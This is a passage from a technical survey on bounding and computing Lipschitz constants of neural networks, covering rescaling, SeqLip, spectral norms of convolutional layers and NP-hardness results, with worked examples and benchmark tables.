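where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of positive scaling factors, one for each hidden neuron. Kuang and colleagues show that this is also valid for activations such as tanh, for which tanh(αz) and α · tanh(z) differ. In the Jacobian, the activations appear as a diagonal matrix of slopes. Diagonal matrices can change places in a product, so the scaling factors on either side of the slopes cancel.

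The idea was tested on a network for classifying handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, trained to at least 97 percent test accuracy. A standard optimizer searched for the 200 scaling factors that make the product of the layer norms smallest. The results were compared with those of ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works layer by layer.

| Bound | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|
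| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement in about a ninth of the time, and it enlarged every certified radius by 22 percent. Kuang and colleagues report that the rescaled product nearly matches the semidefinite bounds for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer. All three values are upper bounds, so the test doesn't show how far any of them is from the true constant.

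Stopping this search early is also safe, unlike stopping power iteration early. Any positive scaling factors give a valid bound if the spectral norms are correct, so an unfinished search only gives a somewhat looser bound than a finished one.

In the small network, the rescaled product is 3, but the true constant is 2. Syed and Hu explain that such gaps generally arise because the product bound holds for every activation function with a constant of 1, including ones that slope downwards. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, the small network computes |2x| − |x − 1|, whose slope is 3 for x between 0 and 1. ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the second neuron can only subtract from the first neuron's contribution to the slope of g.

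Kuang and colleagues work out the same effect for σ(μx) − σ(λx), where μ > λ > 0. If we know only that σ has slopes between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz bound is μ + λ. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the bound falls to μ. LipSDP, the semidefinite program that later methods such as ECLipsE build on, uses this slope restriction. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one feasible solution of LipSDP, so LipSDP's optimum never exceeds the product.

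### Ill-conditioned and misaligned layers

Rescaling single neurons does not help when a layer stretches a combination of neurons that the next layer shrinks. Consider the matrices

W₁ = [5.5, 4.5; 4.5, 5.5] and W₂ = [0.55, −0.45; −0.45, 0.55],

with semicolons between the rows. W₁ stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 10 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. W₂ is its inverse, so it shrinks (1, 1) by a factor of 10 and also leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Applied one after the other with no activation in between, they return every input unchanged, and the constant is 1. Their spectral norms are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10, and by symmetry no rescaling of the two hidden units can lower it.

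Kuang and colleagues analyse the product bound for a deep network with no activations whose matrices multiply to the identity. They prove that the bound equals the true Lipschitz constant, which is 1, exactly when every matrix has condition number 1. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value, so each layer must stretch all directions equally. They conclude that training could reduce the product bound with little change to the function, and their training method is based partly on this idea.

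With ReLUs between the two matrices, the cancellation is only partial. When just the first hidden neuron is active, the Jacobian is the first column of W₂ times the first row of W₁, and its norm is 5.05. This is the ReLU network's true Lipschitz constant, about half the product bound.

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip algorithm accounts for this misalignment. Let u be the direction in which a layer's most-stretched input comes out, and v the direction that the next layer stretches most; both are singular vectors of the layers' weight matrices. The activations in between can only multiply each coordinate by a slope from 0 to 1, which limits how well they can turn u towards v. In the example, u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. The best choice of slopes keeps one coordinate and drops the other, which leaves a vector along u with a component along v of only half its original length. This reduces the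 product from 10 to 5. The other singular directions contribute the remaining 0.05 of the true constant.

For a network with one hidden layer, SeqLip computes the largest norm of W₂SW₁ over all diagonal matrices S of slopes between 0 and 1. Since a norm is convex, it is enough to try slopes of 0 and 1. In the small network there are four combinations, which give g the slopes 0, 2, −1 and 1. The largest absolute value is 2, so SeqLip finds the exact constant and certifies a radius of 2 at x = 3. The slope of −1 never occurs, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. This impossible combination doesn't affect the bound here, but in other networks such a combination can have the largest norm and make the bound loose.

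Deeper networks have too many combinations of slopes to try together, so SeqLip splits the problem at each inner weight matrix. It writes the matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the singular vectors and Σ the singular values, and assigns a square root of Σ to the activation layer on each side. It then maximizes the norm over the slopes of each activation layer separately and multiplies the results. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one.

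Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, a search over a fine grid comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, SeqLip reduces the bound by a factor of nearly 8, but the result is still about 144 times the largest slope found. In theory, the reduction could be much greater under two conditions that trained networks don't meet well: u and v are independent random directions in a high-dimensional space, and every matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest. Roughly half of the coordinates of u and v would then have matching signs, and keeping only those gives an overlap of 1/π. Each activation layer would therefore reduce the bound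 by a factor of π, and nine would reduce it by a factor of about 30,000.

For wider layers, checking every combination is impossible, so Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent to look for the best slopes, a version they call Greedy SeqLip. Wherever they could also compute the exact maximum, the greedy result was within 1 percent of it. However, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is too low, which can bring the final number below the true constant. For large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further. On AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Greedy SeqLip gave 5.45 million, compared with a product bound of 36.2 million, but the smaller number is an estimate and can't be used in a certificate.

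## Bounding the spectral norm of a convolutional layer

The product bound uses the spectral norm of each layer's matrix. For a fully connected layer, this matrix is the array of weights. A convolutional layer has a small array of weights, but its matrix is very large.

### A small kernel and a very large matrix

A convolutional layer takes a stack of n × n grids of numbers, called channels, and produces another stack. A colour photograph, for example, has three channels. Each output value is a weighted sum of the input values in a small h × w window, taken across all input channels, and the weights are the same at every position. The array of weights, called the kernel, has c_out · c_in · h · w entries, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels.

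Convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix with a column for every input value and a row for every output value. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the size of this matrix for a typical first layer, which turns the three channels of a 224 × 224 photograph into 64 channels using 7 × 7 windows. The kernel has 9,408 weights, but the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. That row count corresponds to a window that moves two pixels at a time, which gives each of the 64 output channels 112 × 112 values. Storing every entry in single precision would take about 480 gigabytes, although almost all of the entries are zero.

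At the edge of the image, part of the window has no pixels under it. Zero padding fills the gap with zeros, and circular padding fills it with pixels from the opposite edge, as if the image wrapped around. Most networks use zero padding, but circular padding is much easier to analyse. For example, take a single row of four pixels and the kernel (1, 2, 1). With circular padding, the matrix is

[2, 1, 0, 1; 1, 2, 1, 0; 0, 1, 2, 1; 1, 0, 1, 2].

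Each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant.

### The norm of the reshaped kernel

A common shortcut is to rearrange the kernel into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in · h · w columns and use the norm of that matrix. This matrix maps one window of the input to one output position. A single pixel can affect many outputs because the windows overlap, and the shortcut does not account for this.

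For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the reshaped matrix is a single row with norm √6 ≈ 2.45. But the layer maps the constant input (1, 1, 1, 1) to (4, 4, 4, 4), so its norm is at least 4. A certificate based on 2.45 would give a radius at least 63 percent too large. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) point out in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* that the reshaped kernel is a submatrix of the full matrix, up to the order of its columns, so its norm cannot exceed the layer's. Any error from using the reshaped kernel's norm therefore makes the certified radius too large.

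Multiplying the shortcut by √(hw) gives a valid bound, which we can prove by counting windows. Let T be the reshaped kernel and pⱼ the window at position j, written as a vector.

1. The output at position j is Tpⱼ, whose length is at most ‖T‖ · ‖pⱼ‖.
2. The squared length of the whole output is therefore at most ‖T‖² times the sum of all the ‖pⱼ‖².
3. Each pixel lies in at most hw windows, so that sum is at most hw · ‖x‖².

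The layer's norm is thus at most √(hw) · ‖T‖. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the bound is √3 · √6 ≈ 4.24, slightly more than the true norm of 4.

Singla and Feizi prove that the same factor also gives a bound for three other arrangements of the kernel, with sizes c_out·hw × c_in, c_out·h × c_in·w and c_out·w × c_in·h. Their bound is √(hw) times the smallest of the four norms. Any of the four can be the smallest. In the first layer of a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the four bounds range from 28.9 to 77.3. One pass of power iteration on a reshaped kernel takes about c_out · c_in · h · w multiplications, regardless of image size.

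The bound is exact for 1 × 1 windows, which do not overlap, but it becomes looser as the windows grow. For random kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels, Singla and Feizi found that the bound was 1.38 times the true norm with 2 × 2 windows and 2.55 times with 7 × 7 windows.

### One small matrix per frequency

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) uses the Fourier transform, which represents an input as a sum of waves, to compute the norm exactly for layers with circular padding.

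Consider again a row of n pixels with one channel, and let the input be a wave whose value at position j is e^(iθj). For the wave to close up around the ring of pixels, θ must be a multiple of 2π/n. The kernel (1, 2, 1) produces

e^(iθ(j−1)) + 2e^(iθj) + e^(iθ(j+1)) = (2 + 2 cos θ) · e^(iθj).

The output is the same wave multiplied by 2 + 2 cos θ. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so the squared length of a sum of waves is the sum of their squared lengths. The convolution therefore cannot stretch any input by more than the largest multiplier. With four pixels, θ can be 0, π/2, π or 3π/2, and the multipliers are 4, 2, 0 and 2. These are the singular values of the 4 × 4 matrix above, so the norm is exactly 4.

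An n × n image has n² combinations of horizontal and vertical frequencies. For each combination, a c_out × c_in matrix of complex numbers maps the amplitudes in the input channels to those in the output channels. Each entry is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, at that frequency, of the h × w weights connecting one input channel to one output channel. The layer does not mix frequencies, so its singular values are those of all these matrices together, and its spectral norm is the largest of their spectral norms. If the window in Singla and Feizi's first layer moved one pixel at a time, the full matrix would have 3,211,264 rows, and the method would replace it with 50,176 matrices of size 64 × 3.

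The channels must be combined separately at each frequency. Suppose a layer has two input channels, applies (1, 2, 1) to one and (1, −2, 1) to the other, and adds the results. Each kernel has norm 4, so combining the two norms gives a bound of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66. But the first kernel responds most strongly to a constant input and the second to an alternating one. At frequency θ, the small matrix is (2 + 2 cos θ, −2 + 2 cos θ), and its length, √(8 + 8 cos² θ), is at most 4.

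With m input and m output channels, the method of Sedghi and colleagues takes time proportional to n²m²(m + log n), while a direct decomposition of the full matrix takes time proportional to n⁶m³. Their code has two lines, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the singular values. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) computes all the same singular values by local Fourier analysis, which avoids the logarithmic factor of the fast Fourier transform. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) defines a layer's weights directly as frequency responses. With one channel, the layer's exact norm is the largest magnitude among those responses.

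### Gram iteration

The Fourier method and the reshaping bounds still require computing the norms of smaller matrices. Power iteration approaches these norms from below, so the resulting upper bound can be too small. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ResNet-18. For one layer with 1 × 1 windows, the four reshapings should give the exact norm of 2.05, but power iteration produced a bound of 2.03.

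Their alternative, Gram iteration, starts from the Frobenius norm of a matrix G, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where σ₁ is the largest singular value. This is never smaller than σ₁. The next step replaces G with its Gram matrix G\*G, where G\* is the conjugate transpose. The Gram matrix has singular values σ₁², σ₂² and so on, so the square root of its Frobenius norm is (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)^(1/4). After t such steps, the estimate is

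(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1).

The sum in Gram iteration covers every singular direction, so it contains σ₁ᵖ, and none of its terms are negative. The estimate is therefore at least σ₁ at every step. As p grows, the largest term dominates and the estimate falls towards σ₁. Power iteration stays below σ₁ because it follows a single vector.

For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, Gram iteration gives successive estimates of 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Its largest possible error is also known in advance. The error is largest when all the singular values are equal. With 512 equal singular values, five steps give an estimate 512^(1/64) ≈ 1.10 times the true norm.

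Delattre and colleagues compared power iteration and Gram iteration on random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. Power iteration was on average 0.14 percent too low after 100 passes, which took 10 milliseconds. Gram iteration was less than 0.001 percent too high after 10 steps, which took 2 milliseconds. Gram iteration's repeated squaring makes the matrix entries grow very quickly, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at each step and undoes the rescaling at the end. If it didn't undo the rescaling, the result would no longer be an upper bound.

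For a circular convolution, the algorithm runs Gram iteration on all n² frequency matrices in parallel and takes the largest result. It has to hold all the matrices in memory, and Grishina and colleagues ran out of memory when they used it while training a ResNet-18. This is less of a problem for certification, which needs the bound only once, after training.

### The tensor norm

Grishina and colleagues wanted a bound that, like the reshapings, doesn't depend on the image size. They start from the exact formula. The norm of a frequency matrix is the largest value of |u₁ᵀPu₂| over unit vectors u₁ and u₂, and each entry of P is itself a sum of kernel weights multiplied by waves. The norm is therefore the largest absolute value of

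Σ K(c, d, a, b) · u₁(c) · u₂(d) · z₁(a) · z₂(b),

where K is the kernel, c and d number the output and input channels, and a and b number the rows and columns of the window. The vectors z₁ and z₂ contain the values of the vertical and horizontal waves inside the window. Every entry of a wave has magnitude 1, so z₁ has length √h and z₂ has length √w.

If we replace the waves with any complex vectors of those lengths, the maximum cannot decrease, and it becomes √(hw) · ‖K‖_σ. Here ‖K‖_σ is the tensor spectral norm, the largest absolute value of the sum when all four vectors have length 1. The layer's norm lies between ‖K‖_σ and √(hw) · ‖K‖_σ. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the wave with the largest response is (1, 1, 1), which gives 4. If we allow any vector of length √3, the best one is proportional to (1, 2, 1) and gives about 4.24.

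The tensor norm never exceeds the norm of any reshaped kernel, so this bound is never looser than Singla and Feizi's, and it is usually much tighter. On random kernels, Grishina and colleagues found it 1 to 13 percent above the true norm, while the best of the four reshapings gave a bound 1.6 to 2.6 times the true norm. One pass takes about as much computation as a pass of power iteration on a reshaped kernel.

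The weak point is computing ‖K‖_σ. The standard algorithm updates the four vectors in turn and, like power iteration, approaches the maximum from below. It can also stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues recommend restarting it several times. The result is a proven bound only if the algorithm has reached the global maximum, so a certificate based on it needs more evidence than one based on Gram iteration. The vectors must also be complex, even though the weights are real. In one example with 2 × 2 windows, searching over real vectors gives a bound of 4, but the circular layer has a norm of 8 on 4 × 4 images.

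### Zero padding

Replacing zero padding with circular padding in the calculation can raise or lower the norm. With zero padding, the kernel (1, 2, 1) on n pixels has norm 2 + 2 cos(π/(n + 1)). This is 3.62 for four pixels and 3.99 for 32, so the circular value of 4 is a slight overestimate. By contrast, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) on three pixels has norm 3.41 with zero padding but only 3 with circular padding. This kernel responds most strongly to values that alternate in sign, and an alternating pattern doesn't fit around a ring of three pixels.

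The exact circular norm is therefore not always a valid bound for a zero-padded layer of the same size. To get a valid bound, we can surround the image with zeros to at least half a window's width, so that wrapping around brings in only zeros. The zero-padded matrix is then a submatrix of the larger circular one. For (−1, 2, −1), enlarging the ring from three pixels to four gives a valid bound of 4.

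*Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) shows that, for every image size, the norm of a zero-padded layer is at most the largest norm of the frequency matrix over all real θ, including those between multiples of 2π/n. The reshaping and tensor-norm bounds hold at all these frequencies, so they remain valid with zero padding.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero-padded layers and proves theorems relating the norms under circular and zero padding. The kernel nearly doubles in width at each step, which takes a lot of memory. For example, applying the kernel (1, 2, 1) twice is the same as applying (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) once, apart from effects at the edges. In the paper's tests on 32 × 32 inputs, 100 passes of power iteration again gave values below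 the true norm.

The effect of padding depends on the layer. In the 2023 measurements on ResNet-18, the results for the two kinds of padding differ by at most about 1 percent. In one case, circular padding underestimates the norm, giving 4.39 instead of 4.41, although the paper describes the circular bound as always above the reference. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports much larger errors on random kernels, increasing sharply with the number of channels. These are absolute errors, though, and the norms of random kernels also grow with the number of channels, so the relative error may grow less.

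### Stride and batch normalization

A layer with stride s moves its window s pixels at a time, so it computes only about one in s² of the stride-1 outputs. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) observes that this deletes rows from the stride-1 matrix, which can't increase the norm. The same is true of unpadded layers, which omit the outputs near the edges. A bound that ignores the stride therefore still holds, but it can be much too large.

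When the filter (1, 2, 1) is applied with stride 2, each window is centred on an even-numbered pixel. If we treat the even and odd pixels as two channels, the even channel has the single weight 2 and the odd channel has the weights (1, 1). At frequency θ, the small matrix is (2, 1 + e^(iθ)). Its length is largest at θ = 0, so the norm is √8 ≈ 2.83, compared with 4 without the stride.

Grishina and colleagues use the same rearrangement in two dimensions. It turns a layer with stride s into a stride-1 layer with s² times as many input channels and windows of size ⌈h/s⌉ × ⌈w/s⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This reduces the factor in the tensor-norm bound from √(hw) to √(⌈h/s⌉ · ⌈w/s⌉). Since the result is an ordinary convolution, the Fourier method and Gram iteration also work on it.

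Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which after training multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value among these multipliers. Delattre and colleagues (2023) note that calculations for whole networks rarely include it. Omitting it can make the bound invalid if any multiplier exceeds 1 in absolute value. Multiplying the kernel's weights for each output channel by that channel's multiplier combines both steps into one convolution. The exact norm of this combined layer is never larger than the product of the two separate norms.

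### Results on ResNet-18

The three research groups tested their methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The table shows six of its layers. The Gram iteration and reshaping values both ignore the stride, and the Gram iteration values also assume circular padding.

| Window, channels and stride | Four reshapings | Gram iteration | Tensor norm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 3 to 64, stride 2 | 28.89 | 15.91 | 14.91 | 8.20 |
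| 3 × 3, 64 to 64, stride 1 | 9.33 | 6.00 | 8.56 | 5.99 |
| 3 × 3, 64 to 128, stride 2 | 6.01 | 4.71 | 3.16 | 2.80 |
| 3 × 3, 256 to 512, stride 2 | 11.00 | 9.99 | 5.99 | 5.53 |
| 1 × 1, 256 to 512, stride 2 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 3 × 3, 512 to 512, stride 1 (last) | 7.60 | 7.48 | 7.52 | 6.80 |

Gram iteration gives the tightest bound for layers with stride 1, and the tensor norm is tighter wherever a stride greater than 1 matters. In the last layer, even Gram iteration's bound is 10 percent too high, most likely because the feature maps there are only a few pixels wide, so zero padding affects a large share of the outputs.

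Delattre and colleagues also measured the total time for all the convolutional layers on one graphics processor. Gram iteration took 0.04 seconds, the four reshapings 0.5 seconds, power iteration on the full convolution 0.7 seconds, and the exact Fourier method 185 seconds. Grishina and colleagues timed the tensor norm during training. Recomputing it at every step lengthened an epoch (one pass through the training data) from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds.

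Small errors in the norms of single layers become large when the norms are multiplied. Delattre and colleagues bounded whole networks with Gram iteration and with the four reshapings, then divided each result by the bound from power iteration on the zero-padded layers. For ResNet-18, the ratio was 1.5 with Gram iteration and 88 with the four reshapings. For ResNet-152, the ratios were 1.9 and about 84,000. For ResNet-50, the two methods' bounds differ by a factor of about 2,000, which is far smaller than the gap of about 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found for the same architecture.

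## How hard the exact constant is to compute

The product bound and its refinements can exceed the true constant by orders of magnitude, which is a reason to compute the constant exactly instead. This is easy for the small network, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can do it quickly for every ReLU network.

### Choosing the best activation pattern

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

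Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given n linearly independent vectors h₁, …, hₙ, choose a vector σ with entries between 0 and 1 that maximizes

(h₁ · σ)² + … + (hₙ · σ)².

The allowed vectors σ form a hypercube. The function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1. With n = 50, the hypercube has about 10¹⁵ corners.

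The matching network has n inputs and n hidden ReLUs. Its weight matrix has h₁, …, hₙ as columns, and its output is the sum of the hidden values. If σ is the 0/1 vector marking which ReLUs are active, the gradient is (h₁ · σ, …, hₙ · σ), and its squared length is the quantity to maximize in the original problem. An algorithm that computes the Lipschitz constant would therefore solve that problem too.

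This works only if some input produces the best activation pattern, because the Lipschitz constant depends only on patterns that occur. Here the weight matrix is invertible, so the inputs to the ReLUs can take any combination of signs, and all 2ⁿ patterns occur.

A reduction can also work when some activation patterns are unreachable, as long as those patterns never give the largest gradient. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) gives an example from control theory that is also a ReLU network. A simplified form of it has one input for each edge of a graph and one hidden ReLU for each node. Each ReLU adds the inputs of the edges that start at its node and subtracts those of the edges that end there, and the output is the sum of the ReLUs. The gradient's entry for an edge is 1 or −1 if exactly one of the edge's two nodes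 is active, and 0 otherwise, so the squared length of the gradient equals the number of edges between active and inactive nodes. Maximizing this number is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard.

The ReLUs in this network can't all be active at once, because their inputs always add up to zero. This doesn't affect the constant, because that pattern separates no edges, and in a connected graph every mixture of active and inactive nodes occurs for some input. The constant is the square root of the largest number of edges that a split of the nodes can separate. For a triangle, the best split separates two of the three edges, so the constant is √2. Approximating MAX-CUT within any factor below 17/16 is also NP-hard, so even estimating the constant to within a guaranteed 3 percent is NP-hard in general.

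### Approximation with two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer, even much cruder approximations are hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for the 1-norm and the maximum norm under the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the problem 3-SAT that implies P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves it in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

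Let N be the size of the network's description. Under the hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor of N^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0. The problem is therefore too hard even when the allowed error grows almost in proportion to the network's size. The proof encodes the search for a graph's largest set of nodes with no edges between them as the computation of a Lipschitz constant.

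*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler argument that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within any finite factor, for any p-norm, assuming only P ≠ NP. It relies on an earlier proof that deciding whether a network g with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is NP-hard. Applying one more ReLU to the output gives the network ReLU(g). If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the constant within any finite factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the NP-hard problem.

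This argument does not work without the extra layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with only one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere.

### Networks with few inputs

The first reductions use many inputs, so the problem could still be easier with only a few. A network with few inputs has far fewer reachable patterns, and we can list them. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer divides the d-dimensional input space along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes create at most about nᵈ regions. Each later hidden layer can split every region into up to about nᵈ smaller ones. The gradient is constant on each final region, so the exact constant is the largest gradient norm across the regions. In the small network, the kinks at 0 and 1 create three regions with slopes 0, 2 and 1, so the constant is 2.

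With H hidden layers, this enumeration takes about n^(Hd) steps, times a polynomial in N. This is polynomial time for fixed H and d, but the exponent grows with d. For example, a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs creates at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm confines the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on d. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, a running time of 2ᵈ · n² would be about 10⁹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. Froese and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension for every p, even with one hidden layer. W[1]-hardness is evidence against fixed-parameter tractability, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the Lipschitz constant almost certainly doesn't exist.

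The proof encodes the search for a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node by its numerical label. For each colour, a group of ReLUs produces a narrow spike at the label of every node of that colour. For each pair of colours, another group produces a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the labels of two connected nodes of those colours. No two pairs of nodes have the same label sum. All T = k + k(k−1)/2 groups can be nonzero together only when the selected nodes form a clique.

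Adding an input that shifts all the others together turns this into a question about slope. Each rising spike then contributes 8T to the slope in the new direction. If the graph has a clique, all T groups can rise at once, and the constant is at least 8T². If it has none, at least one group is always zero, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For cliques of three nodes, T is 6, so the question is whether the constant is at least 288 or at most 280. This network has only four inputs, however large the graph is.

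Under the exponential time hypothesis, the same proof shows that no algorithm can run in N^o(d) steps, even if that bound is multiplied by an arbitrary function of d. Enumerating the regions is therefore close to optimal. Froese and colleagues leave open whether a better method could reduce the exponent by a constant factor, for example from d to d/2.

### Deep networks with one input

The exact constant is hard to compute even for a network with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. The tent function ReLU(2x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times produces a zigzag with 2ⁿ straight pieces, so 30 applications, which use 60 ReLUs, produce more than a billion pieces.

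Li, Liu and You let each piece represent one assignment of true and false to n variables, and used later layers to make the slope depend on how many conditions the assignment satisfies. This let them prove that approximating the constant within any factor below 22/21, about 1.05, is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues treated the single input as a string of digits that encodes a list of choices. Combined with the final-ReLU argument, this encoding implies a stronger result: approximation within any factor is NP-hard for deep networks with one input.

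### Exceptions for convex networks

A network is input-convex if all the weights after its first layer are nonnegative, which makes its output a convex function of its input. The two reductions at the start of this section that use one hidden layer produce input-convex networks, so convexity alone does not make the Euclidean constant easy to compute. It does make the constant easier to compute for the 1-norm and, when there are few inputs, for the maximum norm.

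A network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its ReLUs is a convex function. Its slope in a direction c never decreases as the input moves along c, so it is steepest far out in that direction. The ReLUs that contribute to the slope there are those whose weights satisfy wᵢ · c > 0. The steepest slope in direction c is then the sum of max(0, wᵢ · c) over all the ReLUs, whatever their biases.

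For a sum of three ReLUs with weights (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1), the 1-norm constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient, so we only need to check both directions along each axis. The four slopes are 4, 2, 3 and 1, so the constant is 4. The maximum-norm constant is the largest sum of absolute entries of any gradient, which we find by checking every direction whose entries are all 1 or −1. The direction (1, 1) gives the largest slope, so the constant is 5.

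A network with d inputs has 2d directions to check for the 1-norm and 2ᵈ for the maximum norm. Froese and colleagues extend the method to input-convex networks of any depth by solving one linear program per direction. The 1-norm constant then takes polynomial time to compute, and the maximum-norm constant is fixed-parameter tractable. The Euclidean constant has no finite list of directions to check, because the steepest direction can be any unit vector.

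Until August 2026, it was an open problem whether the remaining norms are also tractable for few inputs. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved that the Euclidean constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, even with one hidden layer and no biases. In *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved this for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, and also ruled out algorithms that take N^o(d) steps. They report that Cao, Qi and Wang reached the same conclusion separately, and that an automated AI pipeline proved the Euclidean case. Das's group includes all four researchers who wrote the Froese paper, so the other three proofs are more independent confirmation.

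Approximation is easier for these convex networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues cite a deterministic algorithm by Cao's group that returns a value v of at least (1 − ε) times the constant, so v/(1 − ε) is a valid Lipschitz bound. Its running time includes the factor ε^(−(d−1)/2), which is 10¹⁰ for 1 percent accuracy with d = 11 inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that the exponent of 1/ε must depend on d unless W[1]-hard problems are tractable. Randomized algorithms also exist, but they have some probability of failing, so their results do not prove a bound.

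### A fixed factor when slopes are free

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives an approximation guarantee for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs. It approximates the largest gradient norm when each activation can take any slope from 0 to 1, whether or not an input produces that combination of slopes, rather than the exact constant. SeqLip approximates the same quantity.

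This free-slope maximum is a valid Lipschitz bound, but computing it exactly is still NP-hard. Wang and colleagues compute an upper bound on it with a semidefinite program that replaces each on-or-off choice with a unit vector. This bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the free-slope maximum for the Euclidean norm, and at most 1.783 times for the maximum norm.

Guaranteeing a smaller factor for the Euclidean norm is NP-hard. For the maximum norm, the best possible factor is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but is below 1.783. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghavendra and Steurer that guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard for this norm too, assuming the unique games conjecture, a statement about how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

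These guarantees are compatible with the hardness theorems because they approximate the free-slope maximum, which can be much larger than the true constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has a constant of 1, but free slopes allow both ReLUs to be active at once and give 2. For the earlier network of 100 ReLUs with alternating output weights and equal biases, the true constant is 0 but the free-slope maximum is 50.

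The two quantities are equal in some networks, including Scaman and Virmaux's construction, where every pattern is reachable. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that they are equal in all networks with one hidden layer, no biases and positive output weights. For these networks, the semidefinite program approximates the true Euclidean constant within a factor of 1.25. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because the theorems rule out only exact computation and better approximation factors.

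Wang and colleagues tested the program on networks trained to classify handwritten digits. The table gives maximum-norm bounds for a single score.

| Hidden layers | Largest sampled gradient | Free-slope maximum | Semidefinite bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 578.54 |
| 1 layer of 256 | 306.98 | too slow to compute | 425.04 | 2,697 |
| 7 layers of 64 | 1,130.6 | too slow to compute | 8,327 | 82 million |

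For the smallest network, a search over all 65,536 patterns gave a free-slope maximum of 175.24. A sampled gradient reached the same value, so this is also the true constant, and the semidefinite bound is 6 percent too high. The guaranteed factor does not apply to the deep network, where the bound is 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient.

### Trained networks and small regions

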